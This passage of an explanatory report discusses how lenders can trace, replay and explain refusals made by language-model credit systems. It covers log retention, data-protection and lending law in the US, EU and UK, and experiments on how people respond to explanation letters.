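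A better explanation of the output would probably not have changed this result. If the airline had traced the sentence to an outdated document, this would have been further evidence of carelessness. A trace would have been more useful for finding other customers who got the same answer, and for correcting the source before more of them bought tickets. The case illustrates how a firm can become liable, but it was a small claim before a tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts.

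### Why a replay may fail

Rerunning a logged prompt rarely reproduces the original letter word for word, though the decision is likely to be the same. With the full loan prompt, the model refuses the loan 92 per cent of the time, so a second refusal is likely. But if the model had a 98 per cent chance of repeating the original token at each of 200 steps, it would reproduce the whole letter in fewer than 2 per cent of reruns.

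A different letter is therefore no sign that the log is wrong. A second refusal doesn't confirm that the log is complete either, because the replay would still have produced a refusal 90 per cent of the time if the software had failed to record the fall in income.

Turning down the randomness, where the provider allows it, doesn't fully prevent the same prompt from producing different outputs. FINOS lists variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations and round numbers among the causes. A rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

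The provider may also have changed something that the lender's trace doesn't cover. Many services add a hidden system prompt, and FINOS warns that changes to it can alter answers even when the customer's prompt stays the same. Changes to default settings, to how the service splits text into tokens, or to the numerical precision with which it runs the model can also alter answers. A firm can sometimes pin a version, which means requesting one exact model instead of the newest. This removes one source of change, but the model's output can still vary randomly.

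A lender can tell chance variation from a change at the provider if it has earlier results for comparison. Bollikonda recommends running "golden prompts", a fixed set of difficult real cases, every week. If one of these prompts produced 92 refusals in 100 runs in September and 60 in 100 in November, the drop would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

Tools can also change the result of a replay. If the software looks up the payment history again, it may get a corrected record, and the model may then approve the loan. The software should instead give the model the recorded result.

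Once the provider retires the model, the lender can no longer replay the prompt on it. Running the prompt on the successor model shows what that model would do, which may help the applicant now but can't explain the earlier refusal. A lender that knows the shutdown date should rerun the prompts from its open disputes before then, including the versions with one part removed.

### Reproducing an output and reconstructing a case

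Reproducing an output means running the system again and getting the same text, whereas reconstructing a case means establishing from the records what the system received, what it returned and what people did with the result. In *Response to Consultation*, its comments on a Financial Stability Board report, the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER proposes the term "reconstructibility" for the ability to recover the chain from data and model to human oversight and the person accountable. It distinguishes this from explainability, which concerns how the model behaves.

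A lender may be able to reconstruct a decision without being able to reproduce the model's output, or the reverse. It could use the trace above to reconstruct the refusal years after the provider had retired the model. A bank that runs its own model under tightly controlled conditions might reproduce every word of a letter but have no record of who approved it or whether the customer received that version.

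Bollikonda's stated aim that "every outcome is replayable" mixes the two, as MLflow's claim about reproducible executions does.

Reconstruction is usually enough for an auditor checking whether the lender followed its policy. Finding out why the model refused requires new runs on the same model, but those runs don't have to reproduce the letter.

### Keeping prompts and deleting personal data

A full prompt is the best evidence of what happened, but it may also contain the applicant's income, debts, address and emails, and details of other people, such as a spouse. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids firms to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions where the firm has a legal duty to keep it or needs it for legal claims. A lender therefore can't keep every prompt indefinitely just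 because someone might complain.

OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems with sensitive data to protect store the text separately and put only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then study errors and delays without reading anyone's loan application, and the lender can delete the personal text while keeping the trace. Bollikonda goes further and keeps all raw content out of traces, leaving identifiers and small numbers. Authorised staff fetch the text when they need it.

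This works only while the referenced text still exists in its original form. Once the customer text is deleted, the lender can still show which template, policy edition and model it used, but it can't check what the model received about the missed payment or rerun the case. Policy documents and templates normally contain no customer data, so the lender can keep every edition and delete customer text on a separate schedule.

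Removing names from stored prompts changes the evidence. Some models have treated applications differently according to the applicant's name. If the trace replaces the name with a code, a replay tests a prompt that the model never received and may miss the influence the applicant suspects. It would be better to keep the original text under restricted access until the time for complaints has passed, and longer for any case already in dispute.

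### What firms have to record

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor how it works in use. The article sets minimum contents for the logs of certain biometric systems but not for those of credit systems, so it doesn't expressly require a lender to save the full prompt.

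Article 19 requires the provider of the system to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 imposes a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Banks keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

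Six months would be too short for the applicant whose letter was wrong. If she discovered the error only when she applied again after 12 months, a lender that kept logs for the minimum period would already have deleted the trace. A model that only writes letters after another system has made the credit decision may also fall outside the high-risk category, and these duties then wouldn't apply to the model that made the error.

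In the United States, the clearest rules concern securities rather than loans. FINRA, which oversees broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or themselves), stated in 2024 that firms must supervise chatbot messages to investors under its existing communications rules. The messages count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on who receives them and how many people do.

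That classification affects when a person must review the text. Firms don't have to review all correspondence before they send it, though they need written procedures, staff training and follow-up checks. Retail communications, which go to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days, generally need a qualified supervisor's approval before use. Chatbots fit this scheme awkwardly because each reply goes to one customer, but an error in one retrieved document can put the same wrong sentence in hundreds of replies.

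Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, broker-dealers must keep copies of their business communications for at least three years. The rule covers the message a customer receives, but it is less clear whether it covers the system prompt and retrieved passages used to generate that message. A firm that kept only the required messages could be unable to find the source of an error in them.

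FINRA's more recent guidance comes closer to prompt tracing. Its annual oversight report of December 2025 has a new section on generative AI, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms’ Use of GenAI* (2025). According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the report describes monitoring that includes logging prompts and outputs, recording the model version and reviewing prompts and answers over time. Such reports describe good practice and don't create new rules. This one applies to broker-dealers, so it doesn't set out a bank's duties when it refuses a loan.

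### What banks keep

Many banks record much less than the trace above. WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models* gives results from a 2026 benchmarking study by the trade publication Risk.net. About a third of banks kept no logs for their generative models. Roughly half kept logs but used them mainly for audits or to investigate problems. Only one firm, a specialist European lender, kept and reviewed a complete record of its live models' prompts and outputs.

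The study covered 44 banks, according to *Model Risk*, Risk.net's overview of the results, but fewer may have answered any given question. Six banks, described as "one in five", used tools to monitor the effectiveness of human review, which implies that about 30 answered that question. If about 30 also answered the question about logs, the third without any would be about ten banks. Even in a random sample of 30, the true share of banks without logs could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent.

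The figures also combine very different uses. Missing logs matter less for a tool that tidies up meeting notes than for one that drafts customer letters. The banks described their own practices, so a log counted in the survey may lack the retrieved documents or the exact model version.

Lenders can reasonably keep logs mainly for later investigation, since a disputed refusal requires one, but they may not notice a missing field until a complaint arrives. A lender can check for such gaps by choosing a few recent refusals each month and asking someone outside the team to reconstruct them from the trace alone.

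The staff number and time in the approval field show that somebody approved the letter, but not that she compared its waiting period with the current policy. In WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*, the banks that measured human review tracked figures such as how many errors it caught and how many cases it passed to someone more senior. To measure how many errors its own reviewers catch, the lender could put practice letters with known mistakes into their queue and count how many they stop, while making sure that none reach a customer.

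## Experiments with the people who receive explanations

In February 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British lenders treat their customers, published *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 8,860 adults a series of decisions on credit card applications and included deliberate mistakes, as a lender might when testing its own reviewers. They then tested which kind of explanation helped people notice the mistakes.

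### The letters and the mistakes

The participants came from Prolific, an online panel. Half were men, half were women, and their median age was 38. Each judged five invented applications in random order. For each application, they saw a profile, which they had to treat as true and as their own, and a letter with the decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know, and they earned money for correct answers. The researchers warned them that the lender's algorithm could make errors.

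Each participant received one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random:

- **All data:** six facts about the applicant, such as income and debt collection accounts, each with its source and the average for past applicants. A note warned that the algorithm did not always use every fact.
- **Factors used:** only the facts that the algorithm used in this case, with the importance of each and whether it raised or lowered the chance of approval.
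- **Factors in context:** the same facts, with their sources and averages added.
- **Factors and rule:** the same again, plus the exact rule that produced the decision.

The second kind is closest to a prompt attribution. One acceptance and one refusal were correct, and the other three refusals were mistakes. In the data error, the letter listed a debt collection account that was not in the profile. In the overreliance case, the algorithm refused an applicant because of one such account, although she earned £180,000 and used only 11 per cent of her credit limit. In the ignored-fact case, it refused someone with a late payment and heavy card use without considering their £280,000 income.

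The table gives the percentage of correct judgements with the all-data letter, and the difference in percentage points with each of the others:

| Case | All data | Factors used | Factors in context | Factors and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data error | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Overreliance | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
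| Ignored fact | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Letters that explained more about the algorithm helped slightly with the data error but made people much less likely to challenge a bad decision rule.

The average over all five cases means little outside the experiment, because three of the four refusals were wrong. Someone who challenged every refusal would have scored 80 per cent. The one correct refusal was also an easy case, because the applicant had four debt collection accounts and was using 96 per cent of her credit limit. The experiment therefore can't show whether the more detailed letters would also discourage unfounded challenges.

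The letter warned that the lender would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so people had to identify the problem as well as notice it. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives the share of successful challengers who also picked the right reason from a list. Combining the two sets of figures, about 64 per cent of people with the all-data letter both challenged the data error and identified it, compared with 73 to 76 per cent in the other groups. For the ignored fact, the all-data letter did better, at 31 per cent compared with 14 to 17 per cent. A short list of factors therefore helps people catch a wrong record by more than the two-point difference in the table suggests.

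### Feeling informed

Participants' opinions put the letters in almost the opposite order. With the all-data letter, 62 per cent agreed that they had enough information. The share was 12 points higher with the factors alone, 13 points higher with context and 16 points higher with the rule, so the group that judged worst was the most satisfied. More than 90 per cent of every group considered the information helpful. The ten developers who rated *PromptExp*'s explanations were also giving opinions, and the FCA result suggests that such ratings may be a poor guide to performance.

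Participants were asked how confident they would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Confidence was 72 per cent with the all-data letter and 4 to 6 points higher with the others. Belton and colleagues describe this as confidence in one's ability to challenge a decision, and point out that it rose as actual judgement fell. But someone could be more willing to object to a mistake and still notice fewer mistakes, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The figures on sufficient information are better evidence of a false sense of understanding.

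The explanations did teach people something about how to improve an application. When asked which change to a profile would help most, 67 per cent of the all-data group correctly chose fewer debt collection accounts, and the other letters raised this share by 16 to 18 points. This knowledge can help a borrower improve her chances next time, but the same letter can make her worse at contesting a flawed refusal.

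Participants understood the algorithm's role poorly. Every letter stated that the algorithm helped staff find risky applications and did not decide alone, but only 46 per cent of the all-data group and 34 per cent of those who saw the rule chose the matching description. Those who saw the rule may well have thought that no person was involved because it ended in "Reject the application".

### How far the FCA result carries

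Belton and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. The applicants were imaginary, the product was a credit card, all the participants lived in the United Kingdom and every explanation was a table. The algorithm was a simplified decision tree, which sorts applicants with a few yes-or-no tests, and its rules could go into the letter word for word. The study did not test explanations of a language model's output by its prompt. A lender giving such explanations would have only estimates of what mattered, and its letters could be wrong in ways this experiment did not include.

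The letters also differed in more than their importance ratings. The all-data letter, which had no ratings, was the only one to show the £280,000 income beside an average of £43,166, and the only one to warn that the algorithm might not use every fact. Either difference could have helped people spot the ignored income. No group saw all the facts with their importance ratings, so the experiment can't show whether the ratings or the missing facts did harm.

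Adding the rule is a cleaner test because nothing else in the letter changed. It lowered correct challenges by 2 points for the data error, 12 for overreliance and 5 for the ignored fact. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is sensible. They add that they did not design the experiment to test this explanation, but it fits these figures well.

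Also, some people who accepted the last refusal may not have made a mistake. The researchers classed the refusal as wrong because their own model predicted that the applicant would keep up her payments. But she had paid off 2 per cent of her credit and was using 80 per cent of her limit, so a cautious person might have refused her too.

### Charts, chats and wrong advice

The FCA experiment had no group without an explanation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) included such a group and asked people to act as loan officers. The 306 participants were also members of an online panel, not bank staff. For each of ten loan applications, they made a decision, saw a computer's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right 70 per cent of the time.

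One group saw only the advice. A second could also open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the advice. Two groups reached the same explanations through a chat with fixed buttons, which in one version also drew attention to the factors they had named themselves. For the last group, GPT-4 answered typed questions and put the explanations into fluent prose. The figures are averages across participants:

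| What participants saw | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Chat with buttons | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Chat about own factors | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Chat written by GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% |

All four explanation groups gave up right answers significantly more often than the group with advice alone. They also tended to accept more good advice, though the increase was significant only for the basic button chat. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the advice every time, which would have given them 70 per cent.

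The GPT-4 group read the most fluent explanations but did worst at resisting bad advice. The factors its members named as most important also matched the SHAP ranking less well than those named in the other explanation groups, so they had learned the least about what drove the advice.

The evidence against fluency itself is a little weaker than this suggests. He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. They report a significant difference between it and the dashboard, but not between it and the button chats, so some of the effect may come from chatting in any form. The GPT-4 group also spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for the group given advice alone, and tired people may accept advice more easily. Each person received only about three pieces of wrong advice, so the individual rates are also rough.

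Given this result, loan officers who read a well-written justification beside each recommended refusal may overturn fewer bad refusals than those who see only the recommendation. Professional experience might protect them from this effect, but a lender would have to test that on its own staff.

### Whether people believe a fluent but wrong explanation

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern outside lending, among 308 participants who used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites two 2026 experiments (Palta and colleagues; Fan and colleagues) in which people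 often found a model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

So people do believe wrong answers that come with fluent explanations. But the explanations in He and colleagues' study came from methods that analysed the advice model itself, and that model was wrong about the applicant. A refused borrower may instead receive a plausible but unfaithful letter that gives the fall in income as the reason when the missed payment was decisive.

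The borrower has almost no chance of detecting this, because her income really did fall. None of these experiments tested such a letter, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could take refusals where repeated runs had shown that the missed payment mattered and income did not. They could name the payment in half the letters and income in the other half, then ask people what they would do before applying again. They could measure harm by counting how many people planned to fix the wrong problem.

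Kim and colleagues' result on sources suggests a partial remedy. A letter could name the record behind each reason, such as an entry in a particular credit report, so that the borrower can check it. The borrower could then discover that a record is false, but not that a true record had no influence on the decision.

### Turning scores into a letter

A borrower can't use a table of prompt scores, so somebody has to put it into words, and the wording can add claims that the scores don't support. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) presents an example of this as a strength of language models. An invented applicant has a credit score of 580, with a SHAP value of −0.35, and an income of $25,000, with a value of −0.25. The generated explanation calls the credit score "below the minimum threshold usually associated with approved applications" and adds that a higher score and income would probably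 help. The SHAP values contain no threshold, and they don't establish that a higher score and income would help. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) also point out this second limit in *Explaining Explainability*, a policy paper on credit scoring. A lender can avoid such additions by writing one approved sentence for each possible reason and using the tests to select among them.

Someone also has to choose how many reasons to list. For the loan prompt, the leave-one-out scores rank the missed payment first, the lender's rule second and income third, far behind at 0.02. If the letter has space for two reasons and the lender leaves out its own rule, income becomes the second reason listed, and the applicant might spend a year trying to earn more. It is therefore better to list only reasons whose effect exceeds a minimum size than to list a fixed number.

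Reasons in the middle of a ranking may also be unreliable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest factors kept fairly stable positions, while the others moved a lot. The paper advises further checks before a lender shows customers an unstable factor. It used one dataset and no language models, but a bank whose provider keeps replacing the model has a similar reason for caution.

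Statements of what would have changed the decision are easier to act on, but they give the lender even more choice about what to tell the applicant. In Bauer and colleagues' example, an applicant could reach the required score by earning $60,000 instead of $40,000, by cutting his credit use from 85 to 30 per cent, or by having fewer new accounts and a longer credit history. They warn that a bank might pick the versions that put the responsibility on the applicant and leave out one that would reveal an unlawful influence. Even a well-meaning designer has to limit the number of alternatives. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), another loan experiment, showed three for each application. A lender could reduce its discretion by fixing in advance how it selects alternatives, for instance by always including the smallest change that the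 applicant could realistically make.

The applicant can't act on the score for the lender's own rule, but she might be able to act on the rule's content. If "recently" means within six months, she can wait and apply again. The lender can check whether the model applies a six-month cutoff by moving the date of the missed payment back one month at a time in the prompt and seeing when the refusals stop.

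Printing a bad rule can do harm, since the FCA participants who saw the rule challenged fewer of the wrong refusals. The lender could also tell the applicant which facts the rule leaves out, such as a high income. Belton and colleagues did not test that combination, so the lender would first have to try it on customers and include some letters it knows to be wrong.

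## What a refused borrower must be told

The law limits how a lender can word its reasons for refusing credit. In the United States, a refused applicant has a right to the main reasons. In the European Union, people have a right to learn how an automated decision about them was made, and from November 2026 refused consumers can also demand that a person review the decision. None of these rules mentions attribution scores, so lenders have to work out for themselves which explanations their tests can support.

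### The American refusal notice

American lenders must follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, sets out the rule on refusals in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, the adverse action notice must either give the specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

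A lender that waits for the request could therefore be explaining a decision three months after sending the notice. By then the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model, so it is safer to run the tests straight away.

The notice must give the principal reasons. It isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal policy or fell short of a qualifying score. The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details:

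- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
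- If a single negative factor triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name that factor.

The last point fits the loan prompt closely, because part C is an instruction to decline anyone who has recently missed a payment. If a test confirms that the missed payment caused the refusal, the lender has to name it in the notice.

Regulation B has separate provisions for scoring systems and "judgmental" ones, and it defines a judgmental system as any system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system. A language model that reads an application and returns "decline" may well count as judgmental. That provision is awkward to apply to a model, because it requires the reasons to come from what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. The general duty to describe the factors accurately applies in either case.

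Some lenders will screen applicants with a conventional credit model first, then pass those who remain to a language model. Their refusal notices must give reasons from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if the credit model neither approved nor refused her. A trace can show which stage she failed.

### A method written for scorecards

The official comments describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and lists the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose she gets 20 points for payment history and 40 for income, and the averages are 50 and 55. Her shortfalls are 30 and 15, so payment history comes first. The other method makes the same comparison with the average for all applicants.

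For a scorecard that adds up points, this is the same calculation as a Shapley value. If the analyst fills in missing factors from the narrowly successful applicants, payment history changes the expected total by −30 and income by −15, whichever enters first. The order matters only when factors interact.

Factors interact in a language model, and the model doesn't assign points to each one. The nearest equivalent to comparing points on a scorecard is to replace each fact with one typical of applicants who narrowly succeeded, and measure how far the refusal rate falls. Regulation B accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. A lender can't easily show this similarity for a language model, because there is no scorecard to compare it with.

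### Two circulars that no longer stand

Articles about AI in lending often cite two CFPB circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), dealt with algorithms so complex that a lender can't accurately identify its reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's position was that the lender must give accurate reasons anyway, so it may not use an algorithm that prevents it from doing so, and can't offer its failure to understand its own method as a defence.

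A footnote in the full Federal Register text (2022) applies directly to attribution methods. It warns that explanations calculated after a decision only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models."

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. A lender may not tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop she used, "purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough either.

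The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the circulars were statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and they relied heavily on comments that remain part of Regulation B. A lender still breaks the rule if it ticks the closest reason on a list when that reason is wrong.

The main loss is the agency's published view on validation. A lender could now argue that an untested approximation is good enough, but the argument would be weak. The reasons must still be accurate, and the lender can't know whether they are without checking them against the model's behaviour.

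### What changed in 2026

The CFPB's summary of the 2026 amendments to Regulation B lists no change to refusal notices. The amendments mostly concern discrimination. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a final rule of 22 April that removed the "effects test" and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another, even unintentionally. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

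A second rule, dated 1 May, dropped the reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. It takes effect on 30 June, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*. The change affects what regulators and researchers can learn about refusals in general, but it doesn't remove an applicant's right to be told why she was refused.

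The April rule affects how a lender should read its audits. If a model refuses more applicants when only the race label changes, it is treating identical applications differently, which ECOA still forbids. If the model penalises a postcode where most residents are Black, the CFPB no longer treats the unequal effect as a violation in itself. But intentional discrimination through a proxy such as a postcode remains illegal, as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. It is less clear when a bank "intends" what a rented model does, though a bank that keeps using the model after seeing the audit results would struggle to plead ignorance.

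The courts may also reject the agency's reading of the statute, a possibility that Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* leaves open. If a postcode was a principal reason for a refusal, the notice must name it, whether or not its use was lawful.

### The procedure "actually applied"

The leading European case is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided on 27 February 2025. Lawyers usually call it Dun & Bradstreet Austria or C-203/22. An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer asked how the assessment worked.

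The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains what this requires. Sending the person the algorithm isn't enough, because the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how.

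A detailed description of every step in an automated decision is not an adequate explanation, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. A lender therefore couldn't comply by sending a refused borrower a complete trace or a table of Shapley values. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, adds that the explanation must let the borrower check whether the data were accurate and the processing was lawful.

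One passage in the press release comes close to impact analysis. It suggests that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result "could in particular be appropriate". Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* goes further, interpreting the judgment to mean that such information may be sufficient in cases like credit scoring. On either reading, the Court offers this as one way to explain a decision and does not require it.

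The passage covers changes to personal data. Replacing the missed payment with one made on time fits it well, but deleting the lender's rule doesn't, because the rule isn't data about the applicant. The wording also implies that the same data always leads to the same result. With a language model, the lender can usually give only the chance that a change would lead to a different result.

A lender may regard its system prompt as a trade secret because the prompt contains its lending policy. The lender must then give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access. A bank that rents its model can't hand over the provider's weights, but it can supply its own prompt, records and test results.

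This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but having an employee sign every refusal might not be enough to avoid it. Under an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* explains. A court could reason similarly about a language model's recommendation if loan officers almost always follow it.

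### New rights in Europe, and the British position

Two newer European laws cover decisions that a person helps make. One is the AI Act, whose Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

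A trace can document the system's role, such as whether it recommended the refusal or only drafted the letter. The main elements of the decision are harder to document, because the lender needs to know which facts affected the outcome.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk credit systems to 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems are in the chapter that the European Commission proposed to postpone. A borrower probably can't rely on Article 86 before the end of 2027.

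The revised Consumer Credit Directive applies sooner, from 20 November 2026. A consumer whose assessment involves automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses her credit, it must tell her about these rights. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, and each member state puts it into effect through its own law.

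Britain has no close counterpart to the American list of principal reasons. A lender that refuses an applicant because of information from a credit reference agency generally has to tell her so and name the agency. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on significant decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. The lender must give the applicant information about such a decision, let her comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but aren't bound by it.

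### One refusal under each set of rules

In the running example, the model refuses the full loan prompt in 92 of 100 runs. It refuses in 90 if the lender deletes the fall in income, and in only 8 if the missed payment becomes a payment made on time. The core of each explanation might read as follows:

| Rules | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Regulation B | "You missed a loan payment last month." |
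| GDPR | "Our system used your payment record and your income. Our policy is to decline anyone who has recently missed a payment. If your record had shown last month's payment on time, the system would very probably have approved your application. The fall in your income made little or no difference." |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The GDPR wording, and: "A member of staff can explain this assessment to you. You can tell us if you disagree and ask us to review the decision." |
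| AI Act, Article 86 | "An AI system recommended this refusal and drafted the letter. A loan officer made the decision. The main element was last month's missed payment." |
| United Kingdom | "Our system refused your application automatically because of last month's missed payment. You can comment, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene." |

If the missed payment came from a credit report, the American lender's letter must also include that fact, and the British lender's must name the agency. Neither disclosure counts as giving the reason for the refusal.

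The American reason is the easiest to support with a prompt test, because the lender only has to identify the factor, not explain how it worked. The GDPR wording contains more claims, and each needs its own evidence. The lender's records support the list of data, and repeated runs support the statement about paying on time. The sentence about policy accurately describes the lender's instructions. To claim that the model followed the policy, the lender would also have to show that removing or changing the rule affects the decision.

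### Can attribution scores support these letters?

The lender's own rule has the second-highest score in the loan prompt. This is a difficulty in the United States, where a notice that gave only "our lending policy" as the reason would be insufficient. It helps in Europe, where an explanation needs to describe that policy because it is part of the procedure.

A fact repeated in the prompt could make the letter false. If the missed payment appears in both the account history and a credit report, leave-one-out ranks each mention below the fall in income. Software that printed the highest-ranked fact about the applicant would then give income as the reason instead of the missed payment.

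Even if the lender tests both mentions of the same record together, the explanation should name both sources. If the record is wrong, the applicant may have to correct it in two places, and the next lender will probably look at the credit report.

Analysts can also group too much text together. If they test an applicant's entire email as one part, they may learn that the email caused the refusal but not which statement in it did. "Information in your email" would be too vague for a refusal notice. If the applicant had mentioned that she works as an actor, the lender would have to test that detail separately and name her profession if it was a principal reason, however embarrassing that might be.

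Random variation matters most when several reasons have similar effects. Suppose a different applicant's full prompt leads to refusal in 90 of 100 runs. Replacing her debts with typical ones would lower the true refusal rate to 60%, and replacing her short employment record would lower it to 65%. If the lender runs each version 100 times, it will rank the two reasons in the wrong order nearly a quarter of the time. If it prints only the top reason, two applicants with identical files could then receive different explanations. The error does little harm if the letter lists both reasons, since Regulation B does not require them to be in order of importance.

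The tests measure the model's behaviour over many runs, while the letter explains one refusal. This difference hardly matters for the missed payment. At least 84 of every 92 refusals would not have occurred if the record had shown the payment on time, so the chance that the missed payment decided this one is at least 91 per cent. By the same reasoning, the chance that the mention of falling income decided it is between 2 and 11 per cent. The lender can sensibly leave income out of the principal reasons, but can't promise that it had no influence.

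The law may also require a lender to give a reason that rests on a false claim about the applicant. If the system refuses a loan because of a bankruptcy the model invented, the bankruptcy is the factor the system considered. Replacing it with a reason from the applicant's real file would make the notice inaccurate and hide the mistake. The lender should correct such an error before sending any notice. If the lender misses it, naming the bankruptcy at least gives the applicant a chance to object.

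### An accurate reason for a wrong decision

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can't show whether a refusal was wrong. Two refused applicants could have identical prompts that record a missed payment last month. One did miss the payment, while the other paid on time but the bank credited her money to somebody else's account. Every attribution method gives both applicants the same scores because the model and the prompt are the same, so the scores can't show that the second refusal rests on a false record.

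The scores also leave out facts that never reached the prompt. If an applicant sent a letter from her employer explaining that her income will recover, but the software failed to attach it, the letter would have no score. And the scores cannot show whether it is fair to refuse someone because of a single missed payment, since they measure what the rule does, not whether the lender should have it.

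A serious objection to relying on attribution alone is that a borrower who wants to show that a refusal was wrong also needs a standard to compare it with, such as the true record, the lender's policy or the law.

Attribution can still be useful to the applicant who paid on time. She doesn't know that the bank's record differs or that it affected the decision. If the letter names the missed payment, she knows which record to check. In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, people were better at identifying a false record when the letter listed only the factors that the algorithm had used.

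The lender can then correct the record and run the application again. If refusals fall from 92 in 100 to 8, the error was decisive and the refusal should not stand. If they stay at 92 because the applicant has another serious problem, the record still needs correcting but the decision may be right. Rerunning the application with the corrected fact distinguishes these cases, which attribution alone can't do.

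Attribution can also expose a breach of the lender's own policy. Suppose that under the policy, staff must ignore any fall in income of less than 20 per cent. If a 15 per cent fall raises a borderline applicant's refusals from 40 to 70 in 100 runs, the system is breaking that policy.

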